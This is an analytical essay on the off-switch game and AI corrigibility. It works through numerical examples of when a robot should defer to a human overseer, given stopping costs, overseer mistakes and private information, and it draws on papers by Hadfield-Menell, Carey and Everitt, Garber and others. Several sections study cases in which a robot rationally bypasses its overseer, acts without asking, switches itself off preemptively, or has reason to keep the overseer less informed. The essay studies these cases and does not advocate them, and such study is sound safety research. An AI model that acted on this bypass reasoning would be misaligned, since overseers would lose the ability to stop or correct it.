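Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough, perhaps before it could make itself superintelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself. The agent would also have a reason to switch off even when its overseer wanted it to continue. As with a shutdown caused by lightning, this shutdown wouldn't depend on the action's value to the overseer.

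An agent that has to learn about its environment never observes its own death, so each time it survives a real danger it becomes more confident that the danger wasn't there. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the course of action it follows tends towards zero, even if the risk is real. The value of being off then has less and less influence on the value AIXI expects from that course. AIXI may still believe that an action it has never tried would kill it.

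Freedman and Gleave's 100-round game also adds up payoffs, with 0 for each idle round and 0 for each round after shutdown. If a designer added 2 to the robot's reward for every round it was on, idling for the remaining 99 rounds would earn it 198. The robot would then have a reason to ignore "off" even when the overseer could have said "wait" and none of the robot's actions was worth taking. Designs based on "utility indifference" give shutdown its own utility function and use a compensating reward to make its value equal to that of the ordinary one.

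### When stopping itself has to be harmless

The zero also matters when people judge whether a robot is safe. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask what it takes for a human to stay in control of shutdown. Their robot makes one decision before the overseer answers and another afterwards. With the earlier decision it may influence what she knows or make itself costly to stop. They call a robot "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

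- Obedience: if the overseer tells the robot to shut down, it does so with certainty.
- Vigilance: the robot ensures that she tells it to shut down whenever, given what she knows, the expected value of continuing is below that of stopping.
- Caution: the expected value of shutting the robot down is at least zero, or E[U_o] ≥ 0 in the notation used here.

Subtracting the value of stopping affects neither obedience nor vigilance, because the definition of obedience doesn't involve utility and vigilance depends only on the expected value of D. It does affect caution, which concerns only the value of stopping.

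Carey and Everitt require caution because a robot could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For the robot that botched a roof repair, for example, stopping is worth −10 and finishing is worth −2, so a vigilant overseer would let it finish even if it were obedient. That robot fails the test of caution because −10 is below zero. The robot that improved a leaking roof passes because stopping it halfway was worth 2.

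Together, the three conditions guarantee that the overseer's expected utility is at least zero, which Carey and Everitt call "beneficial". Whenever she would expect stopping to be better, vigilance ensures that she asks the robot to stop, and obedience ensures that it does. The robot therefore continues only when she expects continuing to be at least as good, so on average she does at least as well as if it always shut down. Caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero. Without caution, it follows only that she does no worse than she would by stopping, which may itself be a disaster.

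In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi restates caution as the requirement that immediate shutdown has a non-negative expected value. If we first subtract U_o in every state, immediate shutdown is always worth exactly 0, so every robot meets the requirement, including both the one that wrecked a roof and the one that improved it.

Carey and Everitt interpret zero as a "neutral" level of utility. They say this is without loss of generality, since anyone can shift a utility function until zero is the level they require. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also said "without loss of generality" when they gave switching off a payoff of zero. Each choice is legitimate, but the two are compatible only if being off happens to be neutral. Once zero stands for the neutral level, the value of switching off depends on the facts and can't be set by convention.

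Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as neutral. In the roof examples, neutral was the house before work began. This choice makes money already spent relevant, although that money had no effect on D. Suppose the robot that improved the leaking roof had spent 3 on tiles. Compared with the owner's position before the work, stopping is now worth 2 − 3 = −1, and the robot fails the test. If neutral meant her position after she had paid for the tiles, stopping would still be worth 2 and the robot would pass.

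The meaning of "off" matters too. Carey and Everitt mention a system running an electricity network, which may be dangerous to switch off directly. They think a system should ideally hand control back to its user responsibly when it shuts down. The electricity system might pass if shutting down meant an orderly handover, but fail if it meant cutting the power to the computer.

Caution depends on an average, so a robot can count as cautious even if stopping it would sometimes do great harm. For example, if stopping is worth +12 in half of all cases and −10 in the other half, the average is +1. Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already includes any aversion to risk, so anyone who finds this result too lenient would have to assign the bad cases lower utilities.

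Carey and Everitt define a condition, "outperforming shutdown", that only compares continuing with stopping and so needs no neutral level. They call a robot "non-obstructive" if it would still outperform shutdown if the human changed her values and behaved accordingly. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, as long as the change doesn't make her less vigilant. But the robot with the botched roof outperforms shutdown by 8 because it has made stopping so bad. Non-obstruction therefore doesn't rule out a robot that makes itself indispensable.

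Testing for caution directly would require knowing the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt observe that designers who knew it could build a robot to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. As a partial substitute, Carey and Everitt point to methods that favour small or reversible effects without requiring precise knowledge of what the human values. A designer who wants to keep effects small still has to choose a baseline to measure them against.

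## What the overseer must get right when stopping has a cost

A rational overseer lets the action go ahead if finishing is at least as good as stopping now, that is, if D ≥ 0. This is a different question from whether finishing is good in itself, and the two are guaranteed to have the same answer only when the value of stopping is zero, as in the order example before anything had begun.

Now suppose the robot has placed the order and the supplier has started work. Cancelling costs 5, whether the robot or the overseer does it.

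| | Good order (probability 0.6) | Bad order (probability 0.4) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish (U_a) | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Cancel (U_o) | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Net value of continuing (D) | 11 | 1 | 7 |

The bad order loses 4, but cancelling it would lose 5. An overseer who compares these losses lets both orders finish. Waiting is then worth 2, the same as acting, so Δ is 0. An overseer who considers only whether the order is good cancels the bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 5 = 1.6, so Δ is −0.4 and the robot does better to finish without asking.

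This second overseer knows exactly what each order is worth to her. Her only mistake is about what happens if she presses the switch.

Overlooking the fee does no harm if the fee is small. With a fee of 3, cancelling the bad order is still better than finishing it, and she cancels it without having thought about the fee at all. For any fee k that she overlooks,

Δ = 0.4 × (4 − k)

This is the same formula as for the supplier's fee for releasing reserved stock, except that Δ doesn't level off at zero when k reaches 4, because she still cancels the bad order.

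### Stopping costs and sunk costs

The overseer can also make the opposite mistake and count a loss that stopping would not cause. Suppose there is no cancellation fee, but she has paid a deposit of 5 that she loses whether or not she cancels. The deposit is a sunk cost, so D for the bad order is still −4 and she should cancel. But if the supplier would refund the deposit on delivery, cancelling would forfeit it, and the 5 would be a stopping cost.

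People often treat sunk costs as reasons to continue. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company that was spending $10 million to develop a plane invisible to conventional radar. When the project was 90 per cent complete, a rival began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar, but much faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the remaining $1 million. Another group read about the same rival, but their company had not started work on a plane, and an employee proposed spending its last $1 million of research funds on one. Only 10 of 60 agreed, though both groups were deciding whether to spend $1 million on a plane that was already outclassed.

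The second group might have expected a plane that cost only $1 million to be a poor one, so Arkes and Blumer repeated that version with a cost of $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 agreed. In another experiment, they asked people to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The average was 41 among people who had already invested and 34 among those who hadn't. Past spending may therefore raise an overseer's estimate of U_a as well as her reluctance to stop, though Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimates caused the decision to continue or resulted from it.

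Garland and Conlon (1998) object that the design confounds money spent with progress made. The students who had spent $9 million had also nearly finished, and they may simply have wanted to complete what they had started. This confound makes the effect harder to explain, but it matters less for predicting what an overseer will do, since a robot halfway through a job has usually both used resources and made progress.

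A more recent experiment avoids part of this problem by making both projects require the same further investment. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated a 2001 study by Soman, this time with 821 American adults. Participants learned that the previous year's winner of a competition had worked on a rocket engine, then chose whether to develop a rocket engine or a solar-powered pump for it. With no earlier investment, 10.9 per cent chose the engine, compared with 31.0 per cent when they imagined having already put money into it. For time, the figures were 7.1 and 34.5 per cent. The effect is clear, but about two thirds of those who imagined an earlier investment still chose the pump.

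All of these participants answered questions about imaginary projects. In *Evaluating the sunk cost effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) had people earn a lottery by doing a task, then offered to swap it for a better one, and 23 per cent kept the worse lottery. They attribute about a third of this to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. But in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) found the reverse in a two-stage investment task, where participants were less likely to continue the more they had invested at first. The usual bias did appear when they used hypothetical scenarios. So overseers may not always err towards finishing.

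### Random mistakes

Some mistakes have no consistent direction. Go back to the order before anything has begun, and let the overseer give the right answer with probability r, whether the order is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.6 × 6 × r − 0.4 × 4 × (1 − r) = 5.2r − 1.6

Acting is worth 2, so the robot should ask only if r, the probability that the overseer is right, is at least 3.6/5.2, or about 69 per cent.

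A cancellation fee raises this threshold even if she knows about it. With a fee of k, stopping the bad order saves 4 − k, while wrongly stopping the good one loses 6 + k. The reliability she needs rises from 69 per cent with no fee to 86 per cent with a fee of 2 and 93 per cent with a fee of 3. With a fee of 4 it reaches 100 per cent, and even then the robot gains nothing by asking.

It isn't very realistic for her to be equally reliable about everything, since large differences are usually easier to see than small ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" overseer. Written with D, the probability that she lets the action go ahead is

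π(D) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D/β))

The number β measures how noisy her decisions are. If β is 2, she allows an action with D = 6 about 95 per cent of the time and one with D = 1 about 62 per cent of the time. When D is 0, she allows it half the time. She becomes perfectly rational as β shrinks towards zero, and her chance of allowing any action approaches 50 per cent as β grows.

Theorem 2 of "The Off-Switch Game" gives the incentive to defer when the robot's belief about D is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

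Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

C stands for a correction, where the overseer overrules the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot leans towards acting, so a correction means pressing the switch. If μ is negative, the robot leans towards stopping, so a correction means letting the action go ahead.

If the overseer corrected the robot just as often but independently of D, each correction would lose |μ| on average, because it would replace the robot's better option with its worse one. The robot's expected loss from waiting for these corrections would therefore be |μ| · Pr(C).

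The other product, σ² · E[π′], is what her knowledge of D adds to the expected payoff from waiting. The slope π′ is the rate at which her probability of approval rises with D, and E[π′] is its average under the robot's belief. A steep slope means her answers follow D closely. The variance σ² measures how much the robot has left to learn about D. If E[π′] is negative, so that on average she is less likely to approve better actions, waiting can't be the best move.

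For a normal belief, σ² · E[π′] equals the covariance between D and π(D), which measures how much the two rise and fall together. If we use the covariance instead, the equation holds for any belief, so we can check it on the order with no fee. For a perfect overseer, who overrules the robot 40 per cent of the time, the covariance is 2.4 and Δ = 2.4 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.6. For lightning that strikes 40 per cent of the time, the covariance is zero and Δ = −0.8. Both results match the earlier calculations.

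For the noisy overseer, E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. Her answers are therefore of little use to the robot if β is large, because they then depend only weakly on D. The robot also learns little by asking if she almost always gives the same answer, because π(1 − π) is then close to zero.

When μ is 0, the robot has no preference between acting and stopping, so the loss from corrections disappears and waiting is optimal however noisy the overseer is. If the robot is instead certain of D, then σ is 0 and only the loss remains. Any chance that she will overrule the robot then makes waiting worse than following its own judgement.

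Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this end of the range with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely, so σ is small. The toddler might not understand a problem with the driving, let alone respond sensibly to it, so β is large. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. Their point concerns the capacity to reason, and they add that it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

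An adult passenger can still make a different kind of mistake. Suppose she presses the switch because the car has taken a wrong turn, and the car stops in a lane of fast traffic. She was right about the turn, but she didn't think about where the car would stop. Paying closer attention to the route would not have helped her, and she would probably do the same again.

### Overlooking the cost every time

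To see how a consistent mistake of this kind affects Δ, suppose the overseer ignores a fixed stopping cost k but judges everything else correctly. She allows the action only if U_a ≥ 0, which is equivalent to D ≥ k because D = U_a + k. She therefore wrongly stops every action with D between 0 and k, and decides correctly in all other cases.

Let the robot's belief about D again be normal, and write D = μ + σZ, where Z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The overseer allows the action when Z is at least (k − μ)/σ. The probability of this is Φ((μ − k)/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that Z is below x. To find the value of waiting, we average μ + σZ over those cases and count the rest as zero. The μ part contributes μ times the probability of approval. The σZ part contributes σ times the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff, because the integral of z · φ(z) from any point c upwards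 is φ(c). Measured from the value of stopping, waiting is therefore worth

μ · Φ((μ − k)/σ) + σ · φ((μ − k)/σ)

Acting is worth μ on the same scale. With μ = 2 and σ = 3, the results are these:

| Overlooked cost k | Probability that she allows the action | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 2.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.46 | −0.54 |

Δ reaches zero when k is about 2.64. For any larger overlooked cost, the robot does better to act without asking.

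The average of D is 2 in every row, so finishing is worth less in itself as k grows. When k is 4, finishing is worth −2 on average and stopping is worth −4. The robot prefers to finish something that is probably bad because abandoning it would be worse, and an overseer who asks "is this good?" will get such cases wrong.

The decline is slow at first. When k is small, the actions she wrongly stops are only slightly better to finish than to stop, so each mistake loses little. As k grows, she makes more mistakes and the worst of them lose more.

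Overestimating the cost of stopping has a different effect from overlooking it. An overseer who believes that stopping costs 4 more than it does, perhaps because she includes 4 she has already spent, allows any action with D of at least −4. The next table gives Δ for both errors and two robots, each with σ = 3.

| Her error | She allows the action if | Δ if the robot leans towards acting (μ = 2) | Δ if the robot leans towards stopping (μ = −2) |
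|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks a cost of 4 | D ≥ 4 | −0.54 | 0.12 |
| Overlooks a cost of 2 | D ≥ 2 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| None | D ≥ 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Overrates the cost by 2 | D ≥ −2 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Overrates the cost by 4 | D ≥ −4 | 0.12 | −0.54 |

This pattern doesn't depend on the bell curve. An overseer who overlooks a cost still stops every action she should stop, and every action she allows has a positive D. Waiting for her therefore can't be worse than switching off. It can be worse than acting, because she also stops some actions she should allow. So her mistake can make a robot bypass her only if the robot prefers acting to switching off.

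An overseer who overestimates the cost of stopping allows every action that she should allow, so waiting for her decision can't be worse than acting. But she also allows some actions that she should stop, so waiting may be worse than switching off. A robot that prefers switching off to acting may therefore switch itself off so that she can't tell it to carry on.

Both failures are −0.54 in the table, but bypassing the overseer is worse for anyone who cares about the off switch. It takes away her chance to stop the robot, which is what the game was designed to avoid, whereas a robot that switches itself off too readily may be a nuisance or leave a job half done. In this respect, a tendency to finish what she has started is the safer bias for an overseer.

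These figures assume that the robot knows what kind of mistake the overseer makes. If the robot with μ = 2 believes she overlooks a cost of 4 when she overlooks nothing, it acts without asking and loses 0.45 on average. If it believes she is perfectly rational when she overlooks a cost of 4, it waits and loses 0.54. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model of the overseer to later work.

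A designer could keep the robot waiting by making it less sure of D than the evidence warrants. With k = 4, raising σ from 3 to 4 in the robot's belief is just enough to bring Δ above zero. But if the true spread is still 3, the robot waits even though waiting loses 0.54. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they simulated a robot that receives a noisy estimate of each customer's preferences. More uncertainty always strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty was exactly what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

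### Which actions she gets wrong

The size of an overseer's mistakes matters as well as their number. Wängberg and colleagues offer a general formula for the value of waiting that leaves out the size. They wanted to treat the overseer as a player in the game, without assuming a normally distributed belief or a noisily rational overseer. Game theory assumes that players are rational, so they represent an overseer who sometimes errs as a rational player with a random utility function. With some probability it is her true utility function, and otherwise it is the exact negative, which makes her choose the worse option on purpose.

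The formula needs only five numbers: the probability that D is at least zero, the average of D when it is and when it isn't, and the probability that she decides correctly in each case. Call the two averages m₊ and m₋, and the two probabilities of a correct decision r₊ and r₋. Measured from the value of stopping, waiting is worth

P(D ≥ 0) · r₊ · m₊ + P(D < 0) · (1 − r₋) · m₋

The good actions count when she rightly allows them, and the bad ones count when she wrongly allows them. (In the statement of their Theorem 9, the last term contains r₋ instead of 1 − r₋. The proof has the correct version. As printed, the theorem would make waiting for a perfect overseer worth 2 in the order example, no better than acting, when it is really worth 3.6.)

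Acting is better than waiting if the gains that she wrongly blocks are larger than the losses that she rightly prevents:

P(D ≥ 0) · (1 − r₊) · m₊ > P(D < 0) · r₋ · |m₋|

For the order, both formulas are exact and give the same threshold of 69 per cent. There is only one good order and one bad one, so averaging over good orders loses no information.

Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any belief and any kind of irrationality. But multiplying r₊ by m₊ is correct only if she is as likely to err about a good action with a large D as about one with a small D. An overseer who overlooks a fixed cost makes all her mistakes on actions with D between 0 and k. For the robot with μ = 2 and σ = 3, the formula gives these results:

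| Overlooked cost k | Value of waiting, exact | Value of waiting, by the formula | Δ, exact | Δ, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.64 | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.83 | −0.54 | −1.17 |

When k is 2, the actions she wrongly stops have an average D of 1.04, but the formula counts each as a loss of 3.28, the average for all actions with a positive D. As a result, the robot would bypass her once the overlooked cost passed about 1.2, when it should keep asking until the cost passes 2.64.

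The correction is to use the average of D among only the actions she allows. When k is 2, that average is 4.39 and she allows half of all actions, which gives the exact value, 2.20.

The formula also understates the value of waiting for the noisy overseer, who likewise makes most of her mistakes on actions where little is at stake. The same is true for any overseer who is more likely to approve an action the better it is. The formula can overstate the value of waiting if the overseer's worst mistakes are about the actions that matter most. This could happen if stopping usually did little harm but was occasionally ruinous, and she could not tell which case she was in.

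## When only the robot can see what stopping costs

An overseer can make no error of judgement and still stop an action that it would have been better to allow. This happens if how much harm stopping does depends on a fact that the robot can see and she can't.

In an invented example, a robot is moving a company's database to a new server. Only the overseer knows whether the company still wants the move. Finishing is worth +2 if it does and −2 if its plans have changed. Only the robot knows how far it has got. At a safe point, stopping costs nothing, but in the middle of a write it corrupts the data, which costs 3. The two facts are independent and each has even odds, so the net value of continuing, D, takes four equally likely values:

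| | Safe point (k = 0) | Mid-write (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing is worth +2 | +2 | +5 |
| Finishing is worth −2 | −2 | +1 |

The overseer knows which row she is in, but not which column. If the robot always waits, she lets it finish in the top row. In the bottom row D averages −0.5, so she stops it, which is right at a safe point but loses 1 mid-write. Always waiting is therefore worth (2 + 5)/4 = 1.75 relative to stopping.

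The robot can do better by finishing without asking when it is mid-write and waiting only at safe points. The payoff is then (2 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2. No pair of decision rules can do better, because the robot finishes in every case where D is positive and stops in the one case where D is negative. Under this optimal pair, the robot bypasses its overseer half the time, although they want the same thing and she makes the best use of what she knows.

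The raw values give the same result:

| Finishing is worth | Robot's position | U_o | Payoff if it always waits | Payoff if it waits only at safe points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Safe point | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| +2 | Mid-write | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | Safe point | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | Mid-write | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Average | | −1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Both averages are 1.5 lower than before because stopping is worth −1.5 on average. The gap between them is still 0.25, and it comes entirely from the fourth row, where stopping leaves a corrupted database (−3) and finishing leaves an unwanted one (−2).

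### Who sees the cost

The average cost of stopping is 1.5 in this example. We can keep that average and change only who sees the cost:

| Cost of stopping | Who sees it | Always waiting | Best policy pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 every time | Both | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0 or 3 | Neither | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0 or 3 | The overseer, with or without the robot | 2 | 2 |
| 0 or 3 | The robot alone | 1.75 | 2 |

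If the cost is constant, D is 3.5 or −0.5, and the overseer knows which. If the cost varies but neither player can see it, both must use the same two averages. If the overseer can see it, she knows D exactly and stops the robot only when she should. Always waiting is optimal in all three cases, and is suboptimal only when the cost varies and the robot alone can see it.

Even a high cost leaves deference optimal if the overseer knows about it, as with the cancellation fee of 5 in the order example.

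If only the robot can see when switching it off would cause a loss, deference can fail even when such moments are rare. If the robot is mid-write only once in a hundred times, always waiting lowers the average payoff by just 0.005. But whenever the robot is mid-write, finishing without asking still beats waiting by 0.5.

### Comparing acting with waiting

Acting and waiting have the same result whenever the overseer would let the robot go ahead, so they differ only where she would stop it. If the robot has made some observation o, then

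value of acting − value of waiting = E[(1 − π) · D | o]

Here 1 − π is the probability that she stops the robot. Acting is better than waiting if the expected value of D, counted only where she would stop it, is positive. The formula for Δ contains the same quantity with its sign reversed, but here we calculate it separately for each possible observation by the robot.

Mid-write, the overseer stops the robot only if finishing is worth −2, which has a probability of one half. D is then 1, so acting is better than deferring to her by 0.5 on average. At a safe point, D is −2 in the same case, so acting is worse by 1. She would be right to allow the wanted move mid-write, where D is 5, but this doesn't affect the comparison because the robot would have finished that move anyway.

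The robot's private information gives it a reason to bypass her only if that information can change the right decision. If stopping mid-write costs less than 2, stopping an unwanted move is still better than finishing it, so the right decision depends only on whether the company wants the move, which she knows. The next table varies only the cost of stopping mid-write.

| Mid-write cost | Always waiting | Best policy pair | Loss from always waiting |
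|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

A designer could therefore preserve deference by reducing the loss an interruption causes, for instance by having the robot write in smaller batches. This works even if some loss remains and the overseer doesn't see it, as long as the loss is too small to make finishing an unwanted move the better choice.

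The test takes the overseer's rule as given, but her best rule depends on when the robot waits. To find an optimal pair, we can apply the test to each rule she might follow and compare the payoffs. She has only four possible rules in the database example, but the number doubles with each additional possible observation. Garber and colleagues prove that finding an optimal pair is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for all large games.

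### The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game

The database example is a small case of the Partially Observable Off-Switch Game, which Garber and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. Nayebi calls it "the most general variant of the off-switch game". The players have the same moves as in the original game, but each first gets an observation that depends on the state S, and the two observations may be related.

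Asking does not itself reduce the payoff, and both players know the game's rules and probabilities. In the database example, S consists of what the company wants and how far the robot has got, and each player observes one of the two.

Garber and colleagues point out that the original game could not have revealed the problem, because only the robot lacked information there. They use Proposition 4.3 to explain why that mattered. They call a player's observation "redundant" if it reveals nothing about the state beyond what the other player's observation reveals. If the robot's observation is redundant, the robot always waits in at least one optimal policy pair, and if the overseer's is redundant, the robot never waits in at least one. Neither result requires either player to know the whole state.

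To prove the result for the robot, suppose it sees exactly what the overseer sees. The overseer can then decide as well alone as the two can together, so always waiting is optimal. Now replace the robot's view with a redundant one, which is at best a noisy copy of hers. Always waiting gives the same payoff as before because it doesn't use what the robot sees, and less information can't raise the best possible payoff, so always waiting is still optimal.

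The proposition covers every version of the database example in which always waiting was optimal and the robot had no knowledge of its own. It also covers the signalling game of Benavoli and colleagues, where the value of the status quo is uncertain. Their robot learns about that value only from the human's stated preferences, so it never knows anything relevant that she doesn't. But the proposition's condition isn't necessary for deference. When stopping mid-write costs 1, always waiting is optimal even though the robot's observation is not redundant, since it reveals something about the state that the human can't see.

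Garber and colleagues use their File Deletion Game to show how deference can fail. In the game, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy, which works only on 1.0, or modern, which works only on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

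| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 would get −1 on average from running the code and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 would get +2 on average and agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. In the only optimal pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits on modern code, for an expected payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

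The general test shows why. With legacy code, only a user with version 1.0 would refuse, and her refusal would lose 3. With modern code, her refusal prevents a loss of 5. If the robot runs legacy code without asking, though, it loses 1 whenever the user has version 2.0, because the code fails there. If the robot and the user could pool what they know, they would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2 on average.

*The Oversight Game* (2025), a later paper on when an AI agent should ask a human, describes the finding as showing that private information can lead "even aligned agents to resist shutdown", meaning agents that already have the right goals.

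### Private information about stopping

In Garber and colleagues' examples, stopping is always worth zero, so the assistant's private information is about the value of continuing, U_a. In the database example, the private information is about the value of stopping, U_o. This makes no difference, because subtracting U_o from both payoffs makes stopping worth zero again.

For a second robot, stopping always has a payoff of 0, and finishing its job is worth +2, +5, −2 or +1 in the same four states, with the same observations as before. This robot's private information is about U_a, as in the File Deletion Game. But subtracting U_o, the value of stopping in each state, from every payoff in the database example produces this second game and leaves every optimal policy pair optimal. Both robots should therefore wait at the same points.

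The conversion also works in the other direction. Suppose running the code in the File Deletion Game is worth 0 in every state, and leaving it alone is worth −3 or +5 with version 1.0 and +1 or −5 with version 2.0. All the private information is now about the value of stopping. Always waiting is worth 0.5 and the optimal pair is worth 1.25, so the gap is still 0.75. Any result about private information in one of the two values has a counterpart for the other, because the players' decisions depend only on D.

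The database example is simpler than the File Deletion Game. Being mid-write adds 3 to D whether or not the company wants the move, whereas modern code helps some users and harms others. An effect that Garber and colleagues found in the File Deletion Game might therefore disappear when the robot knows only a cost that doesn't depend on what the overseer wants.

### What the overseer learns when the robot waits

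If a robot waits only in some situations, the overseer can learn something about its situation by seeing it wait. Garber and colleagues call this "implicit communication". When the database robot waits, the overseer can infer that it has reached a safe point. If stopping mid-write has a cost of 3, she doesn't need this inference, because she would stop an unwanted move anyway.

At a cost of 6, she does need it. An unwanted move then has a D of −2 at a safe point and +4 mid-write, or +1 on average, so if the robot always waits, she lets it finish every time, and the payoff is 3. If the robot waits at safe points but finishes without waiting mid-write, and she understands this, she can stop unwanted moves at safe points knowing that she won't corrupt the data, and the payoff rises to 3.5.

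*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example of a robot that warns its operator by waiting. A warehouse robot is about to retrieve an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show whether a shelf bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see. Only she knows how much she minds an accident. If she minds, the retrieval is worth 430 to her with a sound bracket and −840 with a faulty one. Brackets are faulty 30 per cent of the time, so if she knows nothing more, she expects a gain of 49 and lets the robot go ahead.

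If the robot asked every time, the operator would approve every time, and asking would achieve nothing even if it carried no penalty. In Tong's optimal pair, the robot asks only when the bracket is faulty, and an operator who minds accidents takes the question as a warning and stops the robot. Tong sets the penalty for asking at 100, so the robot should ask about a faulty bracket if the probability that the operator minds accidents is above 100/840, or about 12 per cent. This threshold doesn't depend on how common faulty brackets are.

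If she doesn't take the question as a warning, she relies on her average of 49 and lets the robot go ahead. The robot then has no reason to give up any payoff to ask, and the stack falls. Tong gives shutdown a value of 0 "by convention" and assumes that it lasts for only one round, so the model leaves out any lasting loss from shutdown. We can read the 430 and −840 as values of D, which would then include any loss from halting the arm halfway.

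Overseers may well miss what a robot's decision to wait implies. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps about the other player, so they also study a human who infers nothing from the fact that the robot waited. With such an overseer, making the robot better informed never lowers the payoff, provided the robot responds to her as well as possible, but making her better informed can lower it.

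In a variation on the database example, finishing is worth +4, −2 or −5 with equal probability, and stopping is worth 0 at a safe point and −6 mid-write. The robot waits only at safe points, but the overseer ignores this and assumes that stopping is worth the average, −3.

- If she can tell only whether finishing is good or bad, she stops the bad moves, because their average D is −0.5. The payoff is 19/6, or about 3.17.
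- If she can also tell −2 from −5, she stops only the −5 moves. She lets the −2 moves finish because she thinks stopping them would cost 3, although stopping is free whenever the robot waits. The payoff falls to 17/6, or about 2.83.

The robot waits at the same points in both cases. When her information was cruder, her mistake about the stopping cost happened to do no harm. Garber and colleagues note that a robot could have a reason to leave this kind of overseer less informed.

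### How better information can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues prove that a robot can defer less when its overseer learns more or when the robot itself knows less, even if the two players follow an optimal policy pair. We might expect the opposite, because always waiting is optimal when the robot's observation is redundant. Better information for either player never lowers the best expected payoff, but it can make the robot defer more or less.

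Their Proposition 4.9 concerns a better-informed overseer. In the example that proves it, the user's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user knows only the first digit of her version. She refuses if it is 1, because running the code would then be harmful on average with either type. The assistant does best to wait every time, and the payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. (The paper's appendix gives 2/3 at one point, but its own payoffs and its figure give 1.)

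If the user can now see the full version number, she can refuse when it is 1.0, which prevents the loss of 5 from code B, and agree when it is 1.1, where code B gains 3. But refusing under 1.0 would also block code A, which gains 1 there. The assistant therefore runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. The code runs in every case except the one that loses 5, for a payoff of 8/6 = 4/3. The user's extra information raises the payoff, but the assistant asks her half as often.

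A stopping cost that only the robot can see can have the same effect. In another version of the database example, finishing is worth +4, −2 or −5, and stopping costs 0 at a safe point or 4 mid-write. All six combinations are equally likely, and D takes these values:

| Finishing is worth | Safe point | Mid-write |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | +4 | +8 |
| −2 | −2 | +2 |
| −5 | −5 | −1 |

In the first case, the overseer recognises only the serious mistakes, where finishing is worth −5. She stops these and allows everything else. Stopping a serious mistake is better than finishing it, even mid-write, so the robot always waits, and the payoff is 12/6 = 2.

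If she can also recognise the −2 moves, she can stop them at safe points, which adds 2 to the total over the six cases. But she would also stop them mid-write, where finishing is better than stopping by 2. The robot avoids that loss by finishing without waiting for her when it is mid-write, though this loses 1 when the move is a serious mistake. The total is now 13 and the payoff 13/6, or about 2.17. The robot waits for her less often even though she is better at judging moves, because she still can't see what stopping costs.

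Proposition 4.11 concerns a robot that knows less. Garber and colleagues prove it with their bug-fixing example, where the programmer knows her own skill. An attempted fix is worth +2 to a novice if there are few bugs, +3 if there are some and +4 if there are many. The corresponding values for an expert are −4, −1 and +2.

An assistant that can tell all three levels apart waits if there are few or some bugs, and experts then turn it down. If there are many, it goes ahead without asking, since both kinds of programmer gain. All the useful attempts and none of the harmful ones go through, so the payoff is (2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/6 = 11/6. An assistant that can't tell "some" from "many" has to treat them alike. Waiting in both cases would let an expert prevent a loss of 1 but also block a gain of 2, so it goes ahead in both and waits only when there are few bugs. The payoff falls to 10/6 = 5/3.

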